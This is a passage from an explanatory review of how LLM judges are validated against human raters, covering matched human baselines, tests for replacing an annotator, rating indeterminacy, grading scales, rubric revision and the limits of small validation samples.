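Here the judge has an easier task than the experts because the two columns use different targets. The judge's target is the majority label of five experts (or their median when there was no majority), while each expert's target is one other expert's label.

For the first row, we can estimate how much easier it is to match the majority than a single expert. With two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.76 means that two experts agree 88% of the time. If their errors are independent, each expert must be right about 94% of the time, since 0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 0.88. The majority of several such experts is almost always right, so one more expert would match it about 93% of the time, for a kappa of about 0.86. The judge matched it 89% of the time. On these assumptions, the judge makes errors nearly twice as often as an expert, even though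 its kappa with the majority looks equal to the experts' kappa with each other. The judge's kappa has a margin of error of 0.11, so the sample is too small to confirm the difference.

### A fair human baseline

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, correct this mismatch with a matched human baseline. They remove one person from the panel, compare that person's scores with the median of the remaining scores, and repeat this for every person. If $h_{ij}$ is person $j$'s score for item $i$, the baseline is

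$$\alpha_{\text{ref}} = \alpha\left(\left\{\left(\operatorname{median}_{k \neq j} h_{ik},\; h_{ij}\right)\right\}\right)$$

calculated over all items and people, where $\alpha$ is Krippendorff's alpha for ordered scores. They then compare it with the judge's alpha against the median of the whole panel. The judge's panel has one more member, so the match is not exact.

The correction can reverse whether an LLM judge appears better or worse than a human rater. Six people rated how well 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes, explained the reason for the change. GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.75 with the pooled label, slightly below the 0.78 that a held-out person scored against the rest of the panel. Without the correction, GPT-4 would have appeared better than a human rater, because the six people had an alpha of only 0.69 with one another.

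Averages over a whole benchmark can also hide how a judge performs on items that human raters dispute. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2025) grouped items by how much the human raters agreed and measured the judge's agreement within each group. They found that on disputed items, a judge can agree with the majority label more closely than people agree with one another. They recommended reporting results separately for each level of human agreement, and He and colleagues do so.

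But a judge's lead on disputed items may come from how researchers select them. Suppose two people pass or fail a set of answers, and we keep only the answers on which they disagree. They agree with each other on 0% of these answers. Any other rater, even a coin flip, must agree with exactly one of them on each answer, so its agreement with them averages 50%. The coin would appear to outperform the two people because we selected the answers using their verdicts and not the coin's.

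He and colleagues tested for this effect by putting a person in the judge's place. Their data included summaries of Java and Python code, each with three human ratings of whether its content was adequate. On the most disputed summaries, GPT-4-turbo beat the matched human baseline by 0.43 in alpha for both languages. The researchers then treated one of the three human ratings as the judge's and selected summaries on which the other two differed. This human "judge" led by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. On the same summaries and with the same two raters, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30. Its original lead is therefore not evidence that it handles disputed summaries better than people do.

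The commit messages had six raters, so three could be used to select the disputed messages and the other three for the comparison. With this split, GPT-4's lead in judging the explanations shrank to 0.03. GPT-4 kept a small, statistically significant lead of 0.07 in a direct comparison with individual raters, but those same raters had also been used to select the messages.

Selecting only unanimous items also distorts results, because it removes every item on which people differed and so makes human agreement look perfect. When He and colleagues let the other five raters decide which commit messages were unanimous, the sixth person's alpha fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for whether a message described the change and to 0.76 for whether it explained the reason. GPT-4 still scored significantly below both figures, so selection does not account for all of its errors on clear cases.

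### Results for newer judges

He and colleagues ran three recent models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, on the same tasks. They also tested two multi-agent methods, which derive a score from separate assessments by several LLM calls. CodeVisionary's agents negotiate a shared score, while SE-Jury combines the verdicts of different judging strategies. Both used the smaller GPT-5.4-mini to limit cost. The table gives each judge's alpha with the pooled label over all items. "Original judge" is the best judge from the study that first published the data.

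| Task | Held-out person | Original judge | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | CodeVisionary | SE-Jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary content, Java | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Summary content, Python | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Summary conciseness, Java | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.53 | −0.19 |
| Summary conciseness, Python | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.55 | −0.24 |
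| Summary fluency, Java | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Summary fluency, Python | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Commit message: what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Commit message: why | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.37 | −0.04 |
| Code readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The three recent models fell significantly below the held-out person in all 27 comparisons. They also fell short where people agreed with one another. On summaries whose content all three people had scored identically, the models' alphas ranged from 0.52 to 0.68. On commit messages that people had scored unanimously, their alphas were 0.74 to 0.81 on how well the message described the change, below GPT-4's 0.87. Their alphas were far lower on how well it explained the reason, from −0.03 to 0.30, but those figures exaggerate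 the problem because the human scores were so unevenly distributed.

The recent models did not consistently beat the older judges either. One possible reason is that He and colleagues reused, word for word, prompts that the original researchers had chosen for working best with the older judges. New prompts might have narrowed the gap.

There were some exceptions. CodeVisionary matched people on conciseness, and both multi-agent methods scored higher than the held-out person on readability. Neither readability lead was statistically significant in the main comparison, but CodeVisionary's became significant when the judge and the held-out person were compared with exactly the same panel. This is real evidence of a judge agreeing with a panel better than the panel's own members do. But it comes from only 124 pieces of code and nine students who agreed little with one another (alpha of 0.23),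 and both methods did badly on several other tasks. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also beat the baseline on some partly disputed summaries, though selection could again explain this.

For a single measure of how close a judge comes to people, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement, or HCA. On each item, $C_i$ is the average distance between two people's scores and $D_i$ is the average distance between the judge's score and a person's. $R_i$ is the distance we would expect from a scorer who ignored the item and gave each score as often as people do overall. Then

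$$\mathrm{HCA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i (R_i - D_i)}{\sum_i w_i (R_i - C_i)}, \qquad w_i = \max(0,\, R_i - C_i)$$

Random scoring gets 0 and a typical human rater gets 1. Suppose all five scores on a scale are equally common and three people give an item a 5. Then $R_i$ is 2 and $C_i$ is 0, so the item has a weight of 2, and a judge that gives it a 4 is halfway between random scoring and human agreement. If the three people instead give it 1, 3 and 5, their scores are further apart than random scores would be, so the item has no weight.

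On this measure, the best judge scored 0.59 for summary content in Java and 0.66 in Python. For commit messages, the best scores were 0.79 for what changed and 0.91 for why. QwQ-32B, an older open-weight model, scored the 0.91. CodeVisionary scored 1.13 on readability, but GPT-5.4-mini alone scored 0.99, so the negotiation between agents may have added little. A score above 1 means that the judge is closer to individual raters than the raters are to one another. As with raw agreement, this does not prove that the judge has better judgement.

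### Tests for replacing a human annotator

None of these figures tells a developer whether the judge is close enough to use. Calderon and colleagues designed the Alternative Annotator Test, or alt-test, to give a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

1. Hold out one person. For each item, calculate how well that person's label matches the remaining people's labels, and do the same for the LLM. With categories, the measure is the share of the others who chose the same label.
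2. Find the share of items on which the LLM matches the others at least as well as the held-out person does, $\rho^f$, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the LLM, $\rho^h$. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
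4. Repeat for every person, and correct for the number of tests.
5. Pass the LLM if it wins against at least half of the people.

The allowance makes a large difference. Suppose the LLM and a held-out expert do equally well on 76 of 100 items, the expert does better on 16 and the LLM does better on 8. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.84 and $\rho^h$ is 0.92. With an allowance of 0.2, the LLM wins against this expert (p ≈ 0.008), even though it did worse twice as often as it did better. With an allowance of 0.1, it does not win (p ≈ 0.34). A pass therefore means that the LLM is good enough given its lower cost, and the developer chooses how much worse it may be.

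Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten data sets. At least one combination of model and prompt passed their test on nine of them. The exception was MT-Bench, the source of the best-known claim that LLMs judge at a human level. GPT-4o matched the majority label there about as often as two experts agreed with each other, but it did not win against enough experts to pass. This failure is weak evidence against GPT-4o because only about two experts had rated each comparison. After removing one of them, the researchers often had a single person's vote as the standard, and even a good judge will often fail when the labels are this noisy.

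The alt-test also requires the same people to label all or most of the items, which is rare in crowdsourced data. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed this requirement. Their test measures what happens to a panel's agreement when an LLM takes one of its places:

1. Draw a random sample of items, with replacement, from the labelled set.
2. For each item, draw three of its human labels to form a panel.
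3. Make a copy of the panel in which the LLM's label replaces one human label at random.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human panels, $R_h$, and for the mixed panels, $R_m$.
5. Add an allowance of $0.1 \times (1 - R_h)$ to the difference $R_m - R_h$.
6. Repeat the process 300 times, and pass the LLM if the result is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

If the human alpha is 0.60, the allowance is 0.04, so the mixed panels must reliably keep an alpha above 0.56. The allowance grows with how much people disagree, so it is smaller for clear tasks than for subjective ones. In simulations with 200 items and known correct labels, 98% of the LLMs that were more accurate than the simulated people passed the test, as did fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate.

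Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 data sets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set, or 35%. The figure rose to 47% when the researchers counted the best of up to five prompting techniques for each combination. However, choosing the best result on the same items gives a model extra chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 data sets with at least one technique.

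Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on the model. Every judge passed when rating the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed when rating persuasion or hate speech. The worst result came from a data set about loneliness, where people agreed unusually well, with an alpha of 0.90. Replacing one label in three with an LLM's lowered alpha to 0.61 at best. Human disagreement cannot explain that drop, so these judges were making errors.

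One data set consisted of small photographs with correct labels, which allowed a check on real data. The average person was right 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

### What a pass justifies

If a judge passes either test, its developer has good grounds for using it in place of an additional annotator from the same pool, on further items like those in the sample. A pass applies only to that combination of model, prompt and task. The restaurant and loneliness results show that a judge's performance on one task is a poor guide to its performance on another.

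An LLM can pass the test with incorrect labels, because if it makes the same mistakes as people, replacing a person with it leaves agreement unchanged or raises it. Passing also means little when people hardly agree with each other. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, an LLM that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, so they recommend their test only when the alpha is at least 0.2.

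A judge can also pass while it misrepresents some of the people it stands in for. Omar and colleagues tested this on a data set about the safety of chatbot conversations, whose annotators fell into 13 groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the panels came from the whole pool. Only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. The alt-test has a similar weakness. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test for categorical labels always gives the majority label.

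Passing Omar and colleagues' test also doesn't justify replacing the whole panel with an LLM. The test replaces only one of three human labels, so the two remaining people can still outvote the LLM when it is wrong. Pooling ratings from different people partly cancels out their errors, but three runs of the same model tend to repeat the same error, so their majority vote is likely to repeat it too.

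## Whose judgement should the judge reproduce when several ratings are defensible?

Both replacement tests take the human panel as given. But two panels can rate the same items under the same written instructions and produce almost unrelated scores, in which case no judge can agree closely with both.

### Two panels, one set of summaries

Three experts and five crowdworkers rated each of SummEval's 1,600 summaries, which 16 systems had written for 100 news articles. Narayanan scored all the summaries with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and correlated its scores with the experts' average and with the crowdworkers' average.

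| Quality | Judge and experts | Judge and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A weak judge doesn't explain the low correlation with the crowd, because the experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did. Narayanan also tried smaller versions of the model. As model size increased 64-fold, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05. Random noise doesn't explain the low correlation either, because the crowdworkers agreed with one another fairly well.

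The experts and the crowdworkers seem to have responded to different things. The choice of summarisation system explained 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowd's, which is no more than chance would produce. The crowd's scores depended more on which article was being summarised. A developer who wants to rank systems will therefore learn almost nothing from the crowd's scores, though this doesn't prove that the experts' scores are right. The cause of the difference is unknown, but the crowdworkers rated once and anonymously, without the experts' second round, so the procedure may matter as much as the expertise.

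A better judge could not match both panels. If two panels' scores correlate at $r$ and a judge correlates with the first panel at $s$, its correlation with the second can be at most

$$rs + \sqrt{(1-r^2)(1-s^2)}$$

For coherence, the correlation $r$ between expert and crowd ratings is 0.04. A judge that correlated with the experts at 0.89, the ceiling set by their reliability, could correlate with the crowd at no more than 0.49. A judge that correlated equally with both groups could reach at most 0.72 with each.

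### When one person would accept more than one rating

People who hold the same view can also record different ratings. Suppose someone posts "Nice work, genius" under a colleague's report, and raters must mark the comment as toxic or not toxic. It could be friendly teasing or a sneer, and even if it is a sneer, the rubric may leave unclear whether mild sarcasm counts as toxic. Two raters both think either answer is reasonable. One marks it toxic to be safe, and the other marks it not toxic to give the writer the benefit of the doubt. Their ratings look like a disagreement about toxicity, but the raters differ only in how they choose an answer when they are unsure.

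*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of their paper on gold labels, uses the term rating indeterminacy for cases where the criteria allow more than one reasonable rating of an item. This can result from ambiguity or vagueness. Ambiguity is missing context, such as whether the two colleagues are friends. Vagueness is an incomplete definition of the property being rated, such as a rubric that doesn't mention sarcasm. Most rating forms hide both because they make the rater pick one option, a format called forced choice. A form can instead ask for a response set, which is every rating that could reasonably apply.

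Forced choice loses information. Let $a$ be the share of raters who would accept only "yes", $c$ the share who would accept either answer, and $f$ the probability that someone in the second group records "yes". The recorded share of "yes" answers is then $a + fc$, and very different panels can produce the same figure:

| | Accept only "yes" | Accept only "no" | Accept either | Record "yes" | Would accept "yes" |
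|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Panel B (half of the undecided record "yes") | 10% | 30% | 60% | 40% | 70% |

Suppose a moderator removes comments that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic. The moderator should remove this comment if the raters resemble panel B and keep it if they resemble panel A. Recruiting more raters won't show which panel they resemble, because a larger panel only measures the 40% more precisely. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people answer, one can recover the response sets from forced-choice data if and only if the task is "fully specified", with one option for each possible set. Here, the form would need a third option, "maybe", and an instruction to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

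### Effects on the choice of judge

LLMs also differ in which rating they choose when more than one seems acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues studied LLM judges rating the fluency of SummEval summaries, and estimated the probability that a judge that gave the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one. The estimates ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 depending on the model. Two judges with the same view of a summary could therefore get different agreement scores.

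To see how much this matters, the researchers ran eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They picked the judge that agreed best with the human labels, then tested how well it filtered out bad outputs and estimated how common a property was. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced-choice agreement, but its filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with the human ones than those of Mistral Small, which ranked seventh.

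The 30% depends on simulated human response sets, because the data sets held only forced-choice labels. The researchers assumed that some fraction $\beta$ of the people who recorded the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one, and they tried values of $\beta$ in the range they had estimated for the LLMs. If 40% of people record "toxic" and $\beta$ is 0.3, then 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 58% would accept it. They used the same $\beta$ for every item in a task, which is unrealistic, since a blatant insult leaves less room for doubt than a sarcastic compliment. When $\beta$ was below about 0.2, choosing judges by comparing the full distributions of forced choices worked almost as well as using the response sets. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks where many people are unsure, and a developer can check whether a task is like this by collecting both kinds of rating for a small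 sample. In the simulations, 100 such pairs of ratings were nearly enough to make up for the missing information.

### The grading scale

The rating scale can change how well people and models agree, even when a rater's opinion stays the same. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six LLMs score 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Every scale allowed fractions, so a rater could express exactly the same opinion on each. The table shows the intraclass correlation between the students' and models' average scores. Unlike ordinary correlation, this measure falls when one group scores consistently higher than the other.

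| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| SummEval summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| MT-Bench answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the 0–5 scale works best, but the evidence is weak. Its overall lead over the 0–100 scale is only 0.013, another scale did better on two of the benchmarks shown here, and each benchmark supplied just 25 items. The differences between scales also look smaller when measured by the average gap between human and model ratings, which was 11.1% of the range on the 0–5 scale and 12.2% on the 0–10 scale.

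Some of the change came from the human raters. The six men were less consistent with one another on the 0–10 scale than on the 0–5 scale, and their agreement with the models fell from 0.84 to 0.75. The women's fell only from 0.83 to 0.81. The models were also inconsistent across scales, especially on open-ended questions. The average intraclass correlation between a model's own scores on the three scales was 0.96 for moral choices but 0.74 for MT-Bench. Agreement figures from studies with different scales are therefore not directly comparable.

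### Do clearer instructions settle the matter?

*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) separates disagreement caused by incomplete guidelines, which clearer instructions can often fix, from disagreement caused by the content itself. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) provides good evidence that clearer instructions help. Three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts for hate speech. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20 among those who gave their own opinion and 0.78 among those who followed detailed guidelines. A third group got the same question as the second but only a short definition, and its kappa was 0.15, so the detail in the guidelines raised agreement.

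Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested the same idea on both people and models. They took 14 text-classification tasks from political science and rewrote the instructions for one, which asked whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics. Agreement among three human coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several of the 13 LLMs reached an alpha of between 0.54 and 0.64 with the human coders, though two small models did worse with the longer instructions. The coders were the three researchers themselves, labelling the same texts a second time, so they may have shared an understanding that the instructions didn't include. But the models had only the written instructions, and most of the recent ones also improved.

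Neither set of instructions brought agreement close to 1. Some of the remaining disagreement was probably carelessness, but some came from ambiguity in the items. A rater who has a rule about sarcasm may still not know whether two colleagues are friends. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) gives people more context when an item is ambiguous, and has them discuss the item and write new guidelines when they confidently disagree. The context isn't always available, though. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), five annotators still disagreed on borderline items after the researchers had revised the guidelines using about 50 trial samples. All five gave different labels only about 1% of the time, and the researchers took this as a sign that the guidelines were clear. That is weak evidence, since five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time.

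Who clarifies the rules also matters. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five LLM judges apply a rubric, found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, and had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite them without access to any human ratings. On SummEval, alpha among the judges rose from 0.58 to 0.65, while rewriting other clauses had almost no effect. But the judges' rank correlation with the experts did not detectably change (difference −0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On two other data sets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. If a clause has two readings, a model without human ratings has no evidence of which one the experts used. Han and Kim did not test the rewritten rubric with new experts, who might have agreed with the judges better.

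Stricter rules can also change what the ratings measure. Nakamura and colleagues note that counting a keyword would be perfectly repeatable but would usually miss the concept. In the hate-speech experiment, the group with a kappa of 0.78 was applying somebody else's definition. A developer who wants to enforce a policy should prefer those labels, but one who wants to know what users find hateful should prefer the labels from the group with a kappa of 0.20, because the disagreement is part of what they want to know. Clearer instructions therefore favour the judgement of whoever writes them, and the writers often change their own criteria once they start grading.

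### Choosing a target

Where evaluators still disagree, a developer can specify which panel's ratings the judge should reproduce, have the judge predict how people's ratings would split, accept several ratings for an item, or fit the judge to each person.

The easiest choice is for the developer to report who rated the items and how, and to claim agreement with that panel only. Experts are a sensible panel when the task needs skill, but the result may not carry over to other raters. When Nakamura and colleagues gave 165 crowdworkers the same instructions, the crowdworkers agreed with the three researchers less than the LLMs did. To choose between panels, Narayanan suggests checking whether a panel's scores vary with what the developer wants to compare. For ranking summarisation systems, SummEval's experts pass this check and its crowdworkers fail, though a panel could pass and still measure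 the wrong quality.

**Predicting the distribution** keeps minority views and shows which items are contested. It needs many ratings per item, and if raters were forced to choose one answer, the target mixes their views with how they settle doubts. Current models are only moderately good at it. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites recent work in which the spread of models' labels only partly matched human disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. In 95% of comparisons, asking a model what share of people would say "yes" better predicted which items would divide people than asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. Repeated sampling was better at finding the majority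 label, so the best method depends on the target.

Models trained to reason through problems with checkable answers did worse than their ordinary counterparts on the items that divided raters most, beating them in only 18% of comparisons. In a sample of the models' reasoning, those trained this way mostly assumed everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the ordinary models considered people's different backgrounds.

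Small models trained on thousands of items with repeated human labels often predict human disagreement better than much larger LLMs. On random samples of posts about hate speech, the best small model's predicted variance had a correlation of 0.55 with the human variance, against 0.46 for the best LLM. Ni and colleagues report that small models usually did better on the most divided items too, but a model can do well there just by forecasting a nearly even split. The minority held between a third and a half of the votes on each of these items, so a constant forecast of 50% would never be off by more than 17 percentage points. On chatbot preferences, one small model was off by only 9 points on average, even though it had shown no ability to tell which items divide people (a correlation of 0.003). The best LLM was off by 18 points, which is worse than the constant forecast.

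**Accepting sets of ratings** stops the developer from penalising a judge for settling a doubt differently from a human rater. It also lets whoever uses the verdicts decide how to handle doubtful cases. A moderator may treat doubtful comments as toxic, while a researcher may want to count them separately. However, raters have to consider every option, which takes more effort, and the method of Guerdan and colleagues doesn't cover continuous scores. The measure of agreement must also count extra ratings as errors, as their squared-error measure does, because a judge that accepted every rating would always include the human one.

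Sets of defensible ratings can still support useful conclusions. Suppose that out of 100 comments, 30 are clearly toxic, 50 clearly are not, and 20 could be either. The share of toxic comments is then between 30% and 50%. Nakamura and colleagues propose bounds of this kind. They use disagreement among LLMs to find the doubtful texts, and human checks on a random sample to correct the estimate. They measured LLM disagreement on a scale with a maximum of 0.5. On the seven tasks where their coders agreed best, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the coders were unanimous and 0.250 where they split. LLM disagreement is therefore a useful sign that a text is doubtful, but if many texts are doubtful, the bounds may be too wide to be informative.

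**Personalising the judge** gives each person a separate target. The evidence that models can learn these targets from examples is modest. In the *PERSONAJUDGE* experiments, He and colleagues used the same setup to gain ten points on harmlessness but only six on helpfulness, from 50% to 56%. On average, their personalised judges did not significantly beat a rule that always guessed each person's most common answer. Some of the gain did depend on using the person's own examples, because accuracy fell by about three to four points when the examples came from somebody else. But when a person disagreed with the majority, the judges gave that person's answer only 36% to 37% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three options.

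The people who disagreed with the consensus most often were also the hardest to predict, and a majority label represents them worst. The most useful examples included people's spoken reasons for their choices, but collecting those reasons took about five times as long per item as automatically logging their clicks. Storing such records also raises privacy concerns.

Judges do much better when they are given a person's criteria in writing. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a judge with explicit personal rubrics preferred the same response as human annotators in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs. The pairs were easy, since the annotators gave the better responses an average of 0.97 out of 1 and the worse ones 0.12. The result shows that a model can apply stated preferences when the difference between responses is large, but not that it can infer those preferences or choose between responses that are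 close in quality.

*APM* (2026) also reports that a judge giving one overall score for how well a response suits a user may reward general quality, or responses that only look personalised. Giving the judge a profile of the user reduced this but did not remove it. *APM* has the judge score ten style principles separately from 1 to 10, and makes each simulated user equally likely to want a principle followed or broken. If the user wants it broken, the score is subtracted from 11, so an 8 becomes a 3. A model that ignores the user then averages 5.5 whatever the judge's biases, so a higher average is a sign of real adaptation. This works because the researchers assign the preferences at random. Real users share many preferences, such as a liking for clear answers, which makes it harder to tell whether a judge is responding to the person or to general quality.

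## Why do unanticipated cases keep appearing after a judge has been tuned?

Developers rarely get a rubric right at the first attempt, so they tune the judge in a loop:

1. Write a rubric and put it in the judge's prompt.
2. Label a sample of outputs by hand.
3. Run the judge on the sample and find the items where its verdict differs from the label.
4. Revise the prompt to fix those disagreements, then run the judge again.

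*EvalAssist* (2025) presents a tool built around this loop. Users refine their criteria until they feel confident in them, then apply them to a larger dataset. The loop usually reduces disagreement, but it ends when the developer is satisfied or runs out of time, so disagreements may remain.

### People revise their criteria as they grade

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, tested EvalGen, a tool that automates much of the loop. GPT-4 suggests criteria, the user edits them, and EvalGen writes several candidate checks for each, some as code and some as prompts for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user grades outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those grades. Nine practitioners tried it on a system that extracts named entities, such as "Nike", from tweets.

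Grading the outputs changed the participants' criteria, an effect Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first failed any output that included an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. A judge tuned to their first grades would now grade some of the same outputs differently from them.

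A rule about hashtags caused a different problem. Everyone wanted to keep hashtags out of the results, but one participant wanted the system to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check for the hash character, which matched only the second participant's grades. A third participant was unsure what the rule should be and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." In the published version of the paper, Shankar and colleagues add that one person preferred "Nike" to "Nike Shoes" while another was happy with "Nike Shoes", though neither had written this preference down.

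The grades did not always reflect what people thought. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. On a scale of 1 to 7, the nine participants' ratings of how well the checks matched their grades ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4.

Shankar and colleagues point out that the only way to align a judge completely would be to label every output, which "defeats the purpose" of having a judge. This is hard to dispute. They also conclude that people can't fully determine their criteria before they grade outputs. The evidence for this comes from nine people who worked on one task and had little time to revise, so it shows that criteria change early on but not that they never settle. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would help, because the criteria changed in response to the outputs, and they compare the situation to a court that keeps receiving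 new cases. That seems right when the outputs keep changing, but revisions might well become rare if the outputs stayed similar.

Changing the criteria does not always improve them. Changing the rule from "all" to "most" may have made it more sensible, or the participants may have lowered their expectations after seeing many mediocre outputs. In the second case, a judge that kept the original rule would agree with the participants less but might evaluate the outputs better.

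Later studies found the same pattern. Researchers at the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab saw users' criteria change as they viewed more outputs, and built MetricMate, a tool that helps people split criteria into small testable statements and revise them. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people with experience of LLM evaluators refined scores for essays, résumés, patients or products. Nine of them had trouble working out what their criteria should cover, and one asked, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" This study is not fully independent of the EvalGen study, since three researchers worked on both.

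Chopra and colleagues responded with Attune, a tool that reverses the usual order. An LLM first scores the records by comparing them with one another, and the tool then derives criteria and scoring rules that the user can edit. Six of the eight domain experts who tried it found the derived criteria exhaustive for their task. Some users still added their own criteria. One added age to the rules for emergency patients after noticing that blood loss is more dangerous for children. Three others tried extra criteria, saw that these applied to none of the records, and felt reassured. But that only shows that the derived criteria covered the records they already had. The paper leaves open how the rules would change as new kinds of data arrive.

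### What a validation sample can miss

Suppose a developer's criteria are stable, and the judge agrees with the human labels on all 300 items of a fresh random sample. If the true disagreement rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%, so the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. If the judge then grades 100,000 outputs, the sample result is compatible with nearly 1,000 disagreements.

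The sample may also contain no examples of a rare kind of case. A kind that occurs once in 1,000 items has a $0.999^{300}$, or 74%, chance of being absent from the 300. It would then appear about 100 times among the 100,000 outputs. One such kind may not matter much, but there could be many. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical 50 kinds, each occurring once in 1,000 items and together making up 5% of all outputs.

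| Items labelled | Highest plausible disagreement rate after no disagreements | Chance of missing a given 1-in-1,000 kind | Expected number of the 50 kinds missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% | 45 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 74% | 37 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% | 18 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 2.5 |

After labelling 300 items, the developer would still not have seen about 37 of the 50 kinds, and the unseen kinds would make up about 3.7% of later outputs. Labelling 3,000 items would cut that share to about 0.25% but take ten times as much work.

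The developer can estimate this share without knowing how many kinds exist. The standard Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample by the number of items in the sample. In this example, about 11 kinds would appear once, and 11 out of 300 is again 3.7%. The estimate depends on how finely the developer divides cases into kinds, and it assumes that later outputs come from the same source as the sample.

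The 1% limit applies only if the developer did not use the 300 items for tuning. Usually, though, the developer revises the prompt until the judge gets those same items right. Perfect agreement then shows that the revisions worked on the known cases, but it does not establish the limit for other cases. To establish such a limit, the developer needs to test the final prompt on a new labelled sample.

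### Why a longer rubric does not settle every case

An edge case is one that the rubric's writers did not foresee and that the rubric does not clearly settle. We can add a rule for each one, but the philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a reason to expect that more will keep appearing. He used the term "open texture" for the possibility that a word whose meaning has always been clear will become unclear when we meet something new. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law. In his best-known example, a rule forbids taking a vehicle into a park. The rule plainly covers cars and motorcycles. But as *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) notes, bicycles, roller skates and baby strollers also seem to fit the definition of a vehicle, and banning them would be unreasonable.

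Hart concluded that general terms have a settled core of meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of disputed cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that Hart thought a judge can't find the answer to these cases in the rule and must make "a fresh choice between open alternatives", guided by social aims.

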